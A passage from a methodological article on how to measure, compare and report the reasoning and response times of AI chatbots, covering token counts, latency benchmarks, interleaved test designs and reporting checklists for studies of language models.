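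This interval includes network and queueing time, which a product's own timer may leave out. Cabezas Palacios therefore describes the times as part of what the user sees rather than as the provider's computing time. The table gives the averages for each family, with quality scored out of 10.

| Family | Quality | Reasoning time | Response time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8.51 | 48 s | 148 s | 733 |
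| Gemini | 7.97 | 15 s | 46 s | 344 |
| GPT | 7.96 | 81 s | 247 s | 715 |
| Grok | 6.07 | 92 s | 112 s | 194 |

Grok had the longest average reasoning time but the second shortest response time, because it wrote much less code than the others. Ranking the models by reasoning time alone would put Grok last for speed, although users got its finished program sooner than Claude's or GPT's.

Longer reasoning didn't go with better programs. Across all 68 results, the Spearman correlation between reasoning time and quality was −0.094 (p = 0.443). This statistic compares rankings. It would be 1 if more reasoning always went with a higher score, and −1 if it always went with a lower one. With 68 results, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.33 to 0.15, so the test makes a strong positive relationship unlikely but can't rule out a weak one. (The interval treats the results as independent,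 although each prompt produced four of them.)

The correlation doesn't show whether a given model would do better if it reasoned for longer. Difficult prompts may cause both longer reasoning and worse results, which could hide a benefit from the extra reasoning. The results for Gemini fit this explanation, since its programs tended to score lower when it reasoned for longer (correlation −0.540, p = 0.025). Cabezas Palacios interprets the extra time as a sign of struggle. But Gemini is one of four families, and even if reasoning time were unrelated to quality, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one family had a p-value this low. Testing whether more reasoning helps requires running the same prompts on the same model at different effort settings.

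Cabezas Palacios also measured efficiency by dividing each quality score by the reasoning time. Very short times can greatly raise the average of this measure. A score of 8 gives an efficiency of 2.0 after 4 seconds but 0.1 after 80 seconds. One such quick result among nine slow ones would raise the average to 0.29, almost three times the typical value. Something similar happened with Grok, whose average efficiency was 0.42 and whose median was only 0.074.

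The study has other weaknesses as a comparison of models. Cabezas Palacios was the main scorer and sometimes knew which model had written a program. GPT, Gemini and Grok ran on their own websites, but Claude ran through LMArena, a site that gives access to many companies' models, so its waiting times depend on a different service. The GPT model also changed from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 during the test.

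Cabezas Palacios used GPT with extended thinking, and OpenAI mistakenly shortened the thinking time at that level from 10 January to 4 February 2026. At two experiments a week, around seven of the 17 probably fell in that period. GPT's average of 81 seconds therefore seems to combine times from two models and two versions of the same setting.

Hand timing is harder now that GPT-6 in ChatGPT can start answering before it finishes thinking. A tester could stop the clock at the first words or when the display shows that thinking has finished, but has to choose one before the test and state the choice in the report. The Pro level isn't affected because it can't start answering early.

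### Durations that the model writes

Asking the model how long it reasoned is the easiest method but the least reliable. A language model receives and produces tokens, and this process gives it no measure of how many seconds have passed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) makes this point and tests how well models estimate how long their own work takes.

The models estimated how long a task would take before starting it and, in another test, reported afterwards how long it had taken. They also compared the durations of paired tasks, chosen so that the one that looked more complex didn't necessarily take longer. These comparisons were no more accurate than chance, and sometimes less. Results below chance would make sense if the models ranked tasks by apparent complexity, since they would then often pick the wrong one.

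Better models won't fully solve this problem. In the earlier invented example, model B generated 1,000 tokens in 20.6 seconds in a quiet hour and in 39.6 seconds in a busy one. If the tokens are the same, the model has the same information in both hours. If both hours are equally likely, the best single guess is 30.1 seconds, which is wrong by 9.5 seconds every time.

A model can still make an informed guess about how long a response took from its length, since longer answers usually take longer to generate. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) tests this by showing models pairs of conversations and asking which response took longer to generate. Some versions included token counts, and others included each response's start and end times. The study found some awareness of passing time, which varied with model size. But picking which of two responses took longer is much easier than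 giving a duration in seconds, and a token count doesn't show whether the server was slow.

The model may also be unable to guess the time from the length of its reasoning. If the product leaves the hidden reasoning out of the context for the next message, a model asked "How long did that take?" can base its guess only on the visible answer. It may then state how long the task would typically take a person.

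An agent with access to a clock can actually measure how long a task takes, by running a command to read the time before and after the task and subtracting one reading from the other. It needs both readings, so the local hour that ChatGPT had in its context in 2025 wouldn't have been enough. The tester should save the output of both commands, because the agent could still subtract incorrectly or take the first reading late.

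*AgentTime* (2026), a study of coding agents on tasks including long-running ones, notes that an agent can remember everything it did and still misjudge how long it took. The study also examines whether agents give similar estimates for tasks of very different lengths.

A tester can check for this by asking the same questions at several times of day and comparing the stated times with stopwatch measurements. If the real waits double and the stated times stay the same, the stated times don't measure the delay. They may still be interesting as a test of the model's self-knowledge, but they don't belong in a table of speeds.

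### How people interpret a delay

Displayed times and visible waits can also influence the people who grade the answers. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 participants to an assistant that began answering after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Some participants used it for creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others for giving advice, such as improving a reply to a friend. All used GPT-4o, and the text appeared at the same speed once it started.

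Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds. The researchers' software created the extra delay by holding the text back, so the model did no extra thinking. Many participants still took the wait as a sign of deliberation. But some who had long waits became frustrated or wondered whether the system was reliable. The delay had little effect on how people used the assistant, such as how many prompts they sent.

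Tan and colleagues varied the actual wait and didn't test a label such as "Thought for 20 seconds". A label might have a similar effect, because it states directly that the model was thinking. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier study of image generators in which users sometimes rated identical pictures higher after a longer wait.

In a chatbot comparison, this could give a slow model an unfair advantage on any score that depends on judgement. The tester can prevent it by collecting all the answers first, removing the model names and displayed times, and showing graders only the finished text. In the Single-File Test, the person who timed the models also scored their programs, but did so from recordings and not while waiting for the code. A belief that slow models are more thoughtful would have pushed the correlation between reasoning time and quality upwards, so it can't explain the slightly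 negative result.

### Reporting a reasoning time

A report should label every reasoning time as displayed, hand-timed or stated, and give the cues that started and stopped the clock for hand-timed values. The tester also needs to record the product, plan, model, thinking level, date and available tools. Since companies can change a thinking level without renaming it, a screenshot of each answer is useful evidence. Cabezas Palacios published four screenshots with each experiment, one for each model.

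An entry could read: "We tested GPT-6 at High in ChatGPT Plus, with web search on, on 12 November 2026. The median displayed reasoning time was 41 seconds for 16 of 20 answers. Of the other four, three showed no time and one stopped before the task was complete."

These reasoning times shouldn't be used to rank models, because the products may count different things and their thinking levels aren't equivalent. Even among OpenAI's models, a minute at High on one isn't equivalent to a minute at High on another. To find out which product makes users wait longer, readers can compare response times, which are defined the same way for every product.

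Displayed times are more useful for comparisons within a single product. If a tester repeats 20 questions every week and most of the times fall by half from one week to the next, the company may have changed a default or the model. The tester should check the release notes before combining the results. A single unusually long time may mean that the answer used web search when the others didn't.

Missing times should be counted separately, because a missing time doesn't mean the model spent zero seconds reasoning. The user may have selected Instant, ChatGPT may have used its "Fast answers" feature, or the product may simply not have shown the time. Since April 2026, "Fast answers" has given quick replies to common factual questions when a high-confidence answer is ready. Users can turn it off in the personalisation settings.

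Leaving out answers that show no reasoning time can reverse a comparison. Suppose product X shows a reasoning time for only the 12 hardest of 20 questions, with a median of 30 seconds, while product Y shows one for all 20, with a median of 18 seconds. Comparing these medians would suggest that Y reasons for less time, even if Y's median on the same 12 hard questions were 35 seconds.

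## How to compare speed and reasoning effort fairly

People who compare reasoning times may want to know how much work each model did, how fast each could run on the same machine, or how long users wait for each service. Each question needs its own measurement, because queues and hardware speed change the wait without changing the amount of work.

### Counting tokens instead of seconds

Token counts stay the same when a request waits in a queue or a busy server slows down. A tester can count only the reasoning tokens or all output tokens, including the answer.

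Cost per task converts the tokens into money. If $n$ stands for a number of tokens and $p$ for the price of each, the cost is

$$C = n_{\text{input}}\,p_{\text{input}} + n_{\text{cached}}\,p_{\text{cached}} + n_{\text{output}}\,p_{\text{output}}$$

where the output includes the reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, from a company that tests AI models and services, defines cost per task in this way. Cost also covers input, so it includes work that an output count misses, such as reading a long document.

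Cost is most useful when reported with accuracy, because developers can often raise a model's score by letting it generate more text. In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* listed both for a set of reasoning puzzles. OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 60.8% at $0.50 per task, while o3-pro scored 59.3% at $4.16. The two look about equal on accuracy alone, but o3-pro cost about eight times as much.

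Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, also from 2025, compares token use across models. The AI company gave each model simple knowledge questions, maths problems and logic puzzles, and repeated every prompt five times. To keep the longest problems from dominating the average, it divided each model's token count on a prompt by the count for the closed models that used the fewest tokens.

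On the knowledge questions, most models with published weights used around four times as many tokens as these closed models, and Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many. All the models correctly named the capital of Australia, yet they used hundreds of tokens on average for such questions. On the maths problems and logic puzzles, the open models used less than twice as many tokens as the closed ones.

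Open models also differ from each other in how many reasoning tokens they use. On a problem about apple trees, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in full sentences and included more checks of the result, while gpt-oss-120b wrote clipped notes with hardly any formatting. A token count therefore partly measures how wordy a model's reasoning is.

Models can also use fewer tokens on familiar questions. The models used the fewest on the standard versions of well-known logic puzzles and many more on altered versions. A tester who uses famous puzzles may therefore underestimate how much a model reasons about new ones.

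### Reasoning tokens and human thinking time

If token counts reflect effort, a model should generate more tokens on questions that people find harder. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested this with 120 people and 160 short stories. Each participant read the beginning and end of 40 stories and, for each one, chose the better of two possible explanations of what happened in between. They answered as quickly as they could while staying accurate.

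Long items take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before correlating the models' token counts with the participants' average times. The correlation was positive for all seven reasoning models, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. Differences between participants limited how much of the variation in human times any model could explain, and the strongest model accounted for only about 35% of that explainable variation.

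DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also had a positive correlation (0.20) when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was higher (0.33), but the difference could be due to chance.

A single run gives a noisy count. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation rose from 0.41 with one run at temperature zero to 0.55 with the average of 25 runs at the recommended temperature. Both the temperature and the number of runs changed, but Arthur attributes the gain mainly to less noise. The estimates became stable after 8 to 19 runs, depending on the model. A tester who wants to know which questions require the most reasoning effort from a model should run each question many times.

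Arthur's study follows work by de Varda and colleagues, who found a similar relationship across seven kinds of task. Critics of that work doubt that a correlation shows any similarity between human and machine reasoning, and some doubt that reasoning length measures effort at all. A tester doesn't need to settle that argument. The results support using token counts to compare questions within one model, but they don't show that 500 tokens from one model represent as much effort as 500 from another.

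### Why equal counts can mean unequal work

Models divide text into tokens differently. If model A splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and model B splits it into 1,250, B seems to do 25% more work for the same text. Counting characters instead solves this for visible text but not for hidden reasoning. Larger models also do more arithmetic per token.

Outsiders depend on the company's token count when a model's reasoning is hidden. Nous Research compared the text it received with the number of tokens it was billed for. Open models returned about 3 characters per token, which is normal for complete text, but OpenAI's and most of Anthropic's models returned about 0.3 because they showed only summaries of their reasoning.

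The separate counts of reasoning tokens were often unreliable. Anthropic's covered only the summary, and some other models' exceeded the total for the whole response, which is impossible. When a count failed its checks and the reasoning was hidden, Nous Research estimated it from the total and the length of the answer:

$$\text{reasoning tokens} = \text{total output tokens} - \frac{\text{characters in the answer}}{3.1}$$

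If a 620-character answer is billed at 2,000 tokens, this works out to 1,800 reasoning tokens. The total output count is therefore safer to compare, though outsiders can't verify that either.

Costs are also hard to compare because prices change. If a company halves its prices, the cost per task halves even though the model does the same work. Hosts also charge different prices for the same open model. Reporting the token counts and the date along with the cost lets readers recalculate the cost later.

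### Longer reasoning isn't necessarily better

A high token count can come from careful work or from repeating the same steps. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure of a model's internal processing that distinguishes the two. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can see which next token it would predict after each layer. Predictions for common words often settle early, while those for the result of a calculation can keep changing until the last few layers.

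Chen and colleagues call a token a deep-thinking token if the prediction comes close to its final form only in about the last 15% of the layers. In a model with 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. If $c_t$ is the layer at which the prediction for token $t$ settles, $L$ the number of layers and $T$ the number of tokens, the deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens:

$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[c_t \ge \lceil 0.85L\rceil\big]$$

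The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

One study tested eight versions of open reasoning models on three sets of competition maths problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 responses per question. The responses were sorted into five groups, from shortest to longest, and the accuracy of each group was calculated. On average, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.594. When the responses were grouped by deep-thinking ratio instead, the average correlation between that ratio and accuracy was 0.687.

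There were exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B at low effort was more accurate with longer responses on three of the four tests, perhaps because its short responses stopped too soon. The deep-thinking ratio correlated negatively with accuracy in 2 of the 32 combinations of model and test.

These correlations look stronger than they would for individual responses, because averaging within five groups removes most of the random variation. If the groups mixed easy and hard questions, difficulty could also explain much of the negative correlation for length, as it could in the Single-File Test.

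A second experiment controls for question difficulty by comparing responses to the same question. GPT-OSS-120B answered each question 48 times, and the researchers took a majority vote among half of the responses. On the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, accuracy was 86.7% using the longest half and 87.3% using the shortest half. Using the half with the highest deep-thinking ratio gave 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for all 48 responses. The competition has only 30 problems, so the last two figures differ by less than one problem.

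Length was therefore a poor guide to which responses to trust. The deep-thinking ratio did better, but users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can't calculate it because they don't have access to the models' layers. For these products, a tester can use token counts to report how much text was generated and judge quality separately.

### Timing a model without the queue

The most direct way to compare the speed of two models, rather than two services, is to run both on the same machine with no other users. This is possible if the weights are public. Artificial Analysis tests rented systems with 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request and a set number of simultaneous requests. The same procedure would work for two open models.

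For models available only through an API, Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023), in *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, proposed estimating what the time would be without other users. For a prompt of $p$ tokens and an output of $o$ tokens, their formula is

$$t(p, o) = E(p) + (o-1)\,g$$

where $E(p)$ is the time to process the prompt and $g$ is the time for each further token. The formula has $o-1$ instead of $o$ because processing the prompt also produces the first output token. Through an API, the measured time includes an extra term for the network, queueing and interference from other requests.

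To find the two unknowns, the researchers kept the prompt length fixed, requested outputs of different lengths and fitted a straight line to the times. The slope gives $g$, and the intercept gives $E(p)$. They repeated this for several prompt lengths.

They did this in two ways. The "idealized runtime" comes from running a copy of the model on a standard type of processor with standard software. The copy needs the right number and size of layers but not the trained weights, because the weights' values don't affect the speed. The "denoised runtime" comes from the API and uses only the fastest of several trials at each length, since a queue can only add time. (If every trial has to queue, even the fastest includes some waiting.)

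The two estimates can rank models differently. The table applies the published values to a 512-token prompt and a 101-token answer.

| Model | Standard hardware | Company's API, fastest trials |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's davinci | 0.178 + 100 × 0.081 = 8.3 s | 0.045 + 100 × 0.030 = 3.0 s |
| Anthropic's v4-s3 | 0.108 + 100 × 0.054 = 5.5 s | 0.193 + 100 × 0.057 = 5.9 s |

OpenAI's service was about twice as fast as Anthropic's, but its model was slower on the standard hardware, even though it ran on eight processors and Anthropic's ran on four. OpenAI's hardware or software must have been better than the standard setup. The researchers took the measurements in 2022. Someone choosing a service then would have cared about the speed of the service (right-hand column), while someone designing a model would have cared about its speed on the standard hardware (left-hand column).

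The method is partly out of date. It requires details of the model's design, and Narayanan and colleagues already had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI hadn't published theirs. Speculative decoding also means the time per token may no longer be constant.

They also treated prompt-processing time as roughly proportional to prompt length, except for short prompts. That was reasonable for prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, but isn't for some current models. The research group Epoch AI measured the time to first token for prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For GPT-5.6 Terra, an extra 10,000 tokens added 0.07 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds to a prompt of one million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 0.13 seconds at both lengths.

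Which model is faster can depend on prompt length. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Sol starts answering a 50,000-token prompt in 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol. At 850,000 tokens, GPT-6 Sol takes 17.4 seconds and GPT-6.1 Sol takes 15.1.

Researchers still use the 2023 formula for other purposes. For example, *Breaking the ICE* (2025) uses it to estimate energy use and carbon emissions.

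#### MLPerf

MLPerf, a series of tests run by the non-profit MLCommons, keeps the model fixed and compares the machines. In version 6.0, the interactive test for the open model GPT-OSS 120B allows 2 seconds for the first token, at the 99th percentile, and 15 milliseconds for each later one (MLCommons, 2026). The server test allows 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds. MLCommons equates 30 milliseconds per token with about 1,600 words per minute, so 80 milliseconds is about 600 words per minute, which is faster than most people read.

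Other rules stop companies from gaining speed by lowering quality. The system must reach accuracy targets, such as 74.95% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and its average output length must be within 10% of the reference. Someone comparing chatbots can't impose such limits but can report accuracy and answer length next to the times, so readers can see whether a fast model gave short or wrong answers.

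Version 6.1 followed in September 2026 (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*). MLPerf results are not a ranking of models, because each model is tested with its own questions and limits. They also depend on software. According to The Decoder, Nvidia reported running DeepSeek-R1 2.7 times as fast as six months earlier on the same hardware. A comparison on the same hardware is therefore fair only if the software is also the same or equally well tuned.

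Even with fixed software, a machine's speed depends on how many requests it is handling at once. A newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, therefore shows results as curves across different numbers of simultaneous requests, as MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), an investor's blog post, reports that in the November 2026 results, 90% of requests to Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system got their first token within 0.2 seconds when there were five at a time, and within 9.2 seconds when there were 1,536. Each user's speed fell from 161 to 32 tokens per second.

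### An interleaved speed test

To compare two services as users experience them, a tester has to count queueing time as part of the response time and give both services the same chance of a queue. For example, the tester could send the same prompt to both services on three mornings and three evenings.

| Day | A, morning | B, morning | A, evening | B, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 21 s | 18 s | 30 s | 28 s |
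| Wednesday | 19 s | 17 s | 33 s | 27 s |
| Saturday | 20 s | 19 s | 27 s | 29 s |
| Average | 20 s | 18 s | 30 s | 28 s |

Suppose model B is on average 2 seconds faster than model A in both the morning and the evening, but both models are 10 seconds slower in the evening. A tester who times A only in the morning and B only in the evening could get averages of 20 and 28 seconds, and wrongly conclude that A is 8 seconds faster. Timing both models in every session would show that B is faster.

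B's lead isn't yet certain. The six differences (3, 2, 1, 2, 6 and −2 seconds) have a standard error of 1.1 seconds, so the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −0.7 to 4.7 seconds. With 24 sessions and the same average and variation, it would run from 0.9 to 3.1 seconds. Pairing helps here as it does with accuracy scores, since treating the two sets of times as unrelated would give a standard error of 3.3 seconds. Pairing helps less if the two services are busy at different hours.

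A full test could have eight blocks a day for a week, or 56 in total. In each block, the tester sends three prompts to both services in random order, one request at a time, within a few minutes. A script can easily handle the resulting 336 requests. Someone testing by hand could do two blocks a day and toss a coin to decide which service goes first.

Both services should get the same prompts and the same output limit, if they allow one. The limit has to be generous because reasoning tokens may count towards it, and a low limit could cut a model off before it answers. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft, tells testers to control the output length or divide the time by the number of tokens. That makes sense for comparing servers, but a comparison of services should use the total time.

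The tester also needs to keep the computer, connection, location, plan and speed tier the same throughout. The results then apply to that location and tier.

#### Slow answers and failures

The median gives the typical wait, and an upper percentile shows how long the slow answers take. With 168 answers per service, about eight are slower than the 95th percentile, which is enough for a rough estimate. Only one or two are slower than the 99th, so the tester shouldn't report that figure from a test of this size.

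Failures are part of the service, so the tester shouldn't replace them with repeated requests, unlike in an accuracy test. A simple method is to rank each failure as slower than every completed answer. If 6% of requests fail, the median barely changes, but the 95th percentile becomes "no answer". If a failure is on the tester's side, such as a broken internet connection, the tester should discard the whole block and repeat it so that both services face the same conditions.

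To calculate the confidence interval, the tester first averages the differences between A and B within each block, using the time limit as the time for any failed answer. A computer then draws 56 blocks at random, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. This method, called a bootstrap, draws whole blocks to keep together prompts that shared the same server conditions. Server problems can also last all day, so a second week of testing is more useful than extra prompts in the first.

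Epoch AI used a similar design for its prompt-length measurements. Each block contained one request at every length in shuffled order, so slow periods affected short and long prompts alike. Epoch AI then resampled whole blocks in its analysis.

Epoch AI also found that times varied less when all requests began with the same cached text. The typical deviation for Claude Sonnet 5 at 100,000 tokens fell from 0.32 to 0.14 seconds, possibly because the requests then went to the same group of servers. This method is useful for studying a model's design, but it removes part of the variation that a tester would want to measure when studying users' waits.

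### Comparison with Artificial Analysis

Many people use speed figures from Artificial Analysis instead of measuring their own. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current method, version 3.0.0, dated 3 November 2026.

| | Interleaved test | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What it times | Any two services, including chat products | APIs |
| Prompts | Same for both services in a block | Same for all services in a run |
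| Schedule | Eight blocks a day for a week | Every six hours, averaged over five days |
| Load from the tester | One request at a time | Several simultaneous requests |
| Location | The tester's own | One Google Cloud region |
| Summary | Median and 95th percentile | Average of each run's median |
| Failures | Slower than any answer | Speed of zero, plus a separate error rate |
| Uncertainty | Interval from whole blocks | No interval described |

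The two designs agree on the most important points. Both give every service the same prompts and spread the measurements over several days. Artificial Analysis covers far more services than one person could, and its tests include prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and tasks for agents. It also forbids companies to recognise its requests and serve them faster, and uses separate accounts to check for this. An individual tester hardly needs such a rule, because no company has a reason to favour an unknown customer.

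However, a run every six hours covers only four times of day, so it can miss a short daily peak. Averaging medians also hides occasional very slow answers. If one request in ten takes two minutes, the median of each run may not change. The separate error rate doesn't capture these slow answers either, because it counts only requests that fail.

The published speeds can also mislead people who don't know the definitions. Since November, Artificial Analysis has calculated "output speed" by dividing the number of tokens by the whole response time, including the wait for the first token, so the new figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. It also now uses each company's own token count instead of counting all tokens with one tokenizer. These counts include hidden reasoning, but tokens from different models may contain different amounts of text.

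A model that generates tokens quickly can still take a long time to answer if it needs many of them, as QwQ-32B did on the maths questions. Artificial Analysis' "time per task" corrects for this by dividing the tokens each task needs by the measured speed. This figure is an estimate, because the company calculates it rather than timing the tasks. Its "end-to-end time", which it measures on each request, is closer to the wait a user would experience, though it applies to the API and not the app.

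## What a methods section should state

Readers can judge a published comparison only if it explains how the testers got their figures. Several guidelines list what a study of language models should report, and most come from medicine, where researchers have published hundreds of such tests.

### What the guidelines ask for

MI-CLEAR-LLM is a checklist for medical studies that measure the accuracy of language models. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, which has eight groups of items.

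*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for independent testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It covers tests that a program runs and grades, and builds on a draft from NIST.

| Item | Park and colleagues (MI-CLEAR-LLM) | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, developer and version, if possible the minor version | Model version |
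| Access route | Chatbot website, API or the researchers' own machines, and why | Provider, and any known details of how it runs the model |
| Date | Date of access and of the questions | Timestamps, as an example of data to keep with results |
| Separate sessions | Whether questions shared a conversation | No item |
| Repeated runs | Number of attempts, how the study combined them, how well they agreed | Number of trials and how the study combined them |
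| Settings | Temperature and similar settings | Temperature and similar settings, reasoning effort |
| Memory | Memory between sessions, "when known" | No item |
| Personalisation | Custom instructions, as part of the prompt | No item |
| Response time | Processing time, only for models on the researchers' own machines | No item |

MI-CLEAR-LLM covers memory only weakly. Researchers who never looked at the memory setting don't know whether it was on, so they can leave it out and still satisfy the checklist item. A stricter rule would require them to report the setting as "on", "off" or "not checked".

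One of the checklist's model sentences comes from a 2024 study that put each question to ChatGPT three times "in three distinct sessions". For a product with memory, that sentence should now also state whether memory was off.

Park and colleagues consider chatbot websites generally unsuitable for measuring accuracy on standalone questions and recommend separate API requests instead. The checklist still allows studies of the product itself, because it includes an item for researchers to explain their choice of access route.

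The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, which tested answers to parents' questions about vitamin D deficiency, CHART says researchers should report model identifiers, describe how they developed their prompts and put their questions, and archive the responses. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, a study of questions about visual field defects, also recorded access routes and testing dates in following CHART. Neither study mentions memory, personalisation or response time in its account of what CHART recommends.

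TRIPOD-LLM, published in July 2024, extends an older guideline for medical prediction models. Park and colleagues count it and CHART among the broader guidelines, which cover a whole paper from title to conclusions and focus less on how researchers choose and use a model. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of key items drawn from TRIPOD-LLM and the first version of MI-CLEAR-LLM. The list includes the model version, access date, API use, number of attempts and temperature, but not memory, personalisation or response time.

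NIST released its draft AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft advises testers to state what they want to measure, report the uncertainty of their scores and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft also treats internet access as an important choice, because a model may look up the answers. Neither the announcement nor Smith's summary mentions memory, personalisation or response time. These matter more to someone typing into a chat product than to the draft's main audience, technical staff who usually test models with scripts.

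Researchers have many checklists to choose from. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen published another, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, in February 2026.

### How often studies report these details

Two audits counted how many published studies gave such details. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) covered 159 studies published in leading medical journals between November 2022 and June 2024. Suh and colleagues checked 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024.

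| Detail reported | Ko and colleagues, 159 medical studies | Suh and colleagues, 246 radiology studies |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | 100% | 100% |
| Version | 96.9% | 27.6% (exact version) |
| Access route | 52.8% | 25.2% (whether the study used an API) |
| Date of the questions | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Separate or shared chats | 34.0% | Not counted |
| Prompt wording | 49.1% | 41.1% (full prompts) |
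| Repeats and randomness | 15.1% | 22.8% (number of attempts) |

The large gap in version reporting probably comes from different definitions. All 18 radiology studies in the first audit reported a version, so radiologists don't seem to be unusually careless. Suh and colleagues looked for the exact version, whereas the first audit may have accepted a label such as "GPT-4". The stricter count is more useful because one label can cover several models. For example, Park and colleagues note that "gpt-4o" could mean any of three versions released between May and November 2024.

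In the first audit, the median study met 6 of the 14 items, and the best two met 11. Only about a third of the studies stated whether questions had shared a chat, so readers of the others can't tell whether earlier answers affected later ones. Neither audit counted how many studies reported the memory setting.

These figures don't show that researchers ignored the reporting guidelines. MI-CLEAR-LLM appeared in September 2024, after every study in the first audit. Suh and colleagues compared studies from before and after the publication of TRIPOD-LLM and found no clear improvement in how the studies described their models. The share giving the exact version went from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share giving the access date went from 37.1% to 34.4%. The share giving full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. But the later group covers only about five months, and researchers must have written many of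 those papers before the guideline existed. A fair test of the guidelines would need studies from 2025 and 2026.

Smaller reviews found similar gaps. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies of chatbots that hold longer conversations. None gave its prompts in full, two reported model settings, and one referred to a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that they often left out details of the model setup and prompts.

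### A model methods statement

The following statement describes an invented test of two chat products, X and Y, on 42 factual questions. Each line is followed by the alternative explanation it lets a reader rule out.

1. *"We used the websites of product X (menu label 'X-4 Thinking', effort High) and product Y (menu label 'Y-2 Pro', effort High)."* A reader can rule out that one product was running its quick default model or lowest effort setting, though "High" may mean different amounts of reasoning in the two products.

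2. *"Both accounts had the $20 monthly plan. Neither product showed a usage-limit notice, and we checked the menu label after every session."* This makes it unlikely that a smaller model took over partway through the test.

3. *"We ran sessions at 08:00 and 19:00 GMT every day from Monday 9 to Sunday 15 November 2026. Both products got each question within five minutes of each other, and a coin toss decided which went first."* The difference can't come from testing one product at a busy hour and the other at a quiet one.

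4. *"We ran every session in Leeds, England, on one laptop and one home connection."* This rules out a slower connection for one product, and different answers caused by testing the products in different places.

5. *"Both accounts were new. Memory and the use of past chats were off, the custom instructions were empty, and the personality was the default."* If the switches worked, no stored information about the testers shaped the answers.

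6. *"On 7 November, with memory on, we told each product an invented fact. New chats recalled it in 3 of 3 attempts with memory on and 0 of 5 with memory off. A second check on 16 November, with a new fact, gave the same result."* A reader can rule out a memory switch that plainly didn't work, though a stored preference could still affect answers without being mentioned.

7. *"Every attempt had its own new chat, with one question and one answer."* Earlier questions and answers in the same conversation can't have influenced the result.

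8. *"We asked each product every question three times, on three different days, and counted all 126 answers."* This rules out that the testers kept only the best answer to each question.

9. *"Web search was off in both products. We could not turn off code execution in Y, which used it in 4 of its 126 answers."* Neither product can have won by looking up the answers, and a reader can see that running code could explain a lead of at most four answers for Y.

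10. *"Two people graded the answers without seeing the product names or the response times."* A grader's preference for one company, or for answers that took longer, can't explain the difference.

11. *"We took response times from a screen recording, from sending the question to the last word of the answer. They include network delays and queues, so they do not show how fast either model runs. We did not use the reasoning times that the products display."* This rules out that the testers stopped the clock at the first word for one product and at the last word for the other.

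12. *"Three chats with Y ended in an error. We repeated them to measure accuracy, and ranked them as slower than any completed answer to measure speed. The supplement contains all 255 chats and screenshots of the settings."* A reader can rule out that Y looks more reliable or faster only because the testers dropped its failures.

The statement takes up less than a page. The checklists already cover much of it, but the lines on the memory check, the order of the questions and the timing go further than MI-CLEAR-LLM or the International Network's guide.

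Line 9 shows how to report something the testers couldn't control. Stating that Y ran code in four answers is more useful than writing "tools off where possible", because readers can work out how much running code could have affected the results. If the testers hadn't been able to see when Y ran code, they should have said so.

A study of what ordinary users get would need different versions of lines 5 and 6. They would state that memory was on, how old the accounts were, and what share of participants had written custom instructions. Readers could not rule out stored information as a cause of the differences, but its effect is part of what such a study is meant to measure.

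### If the product has already changed

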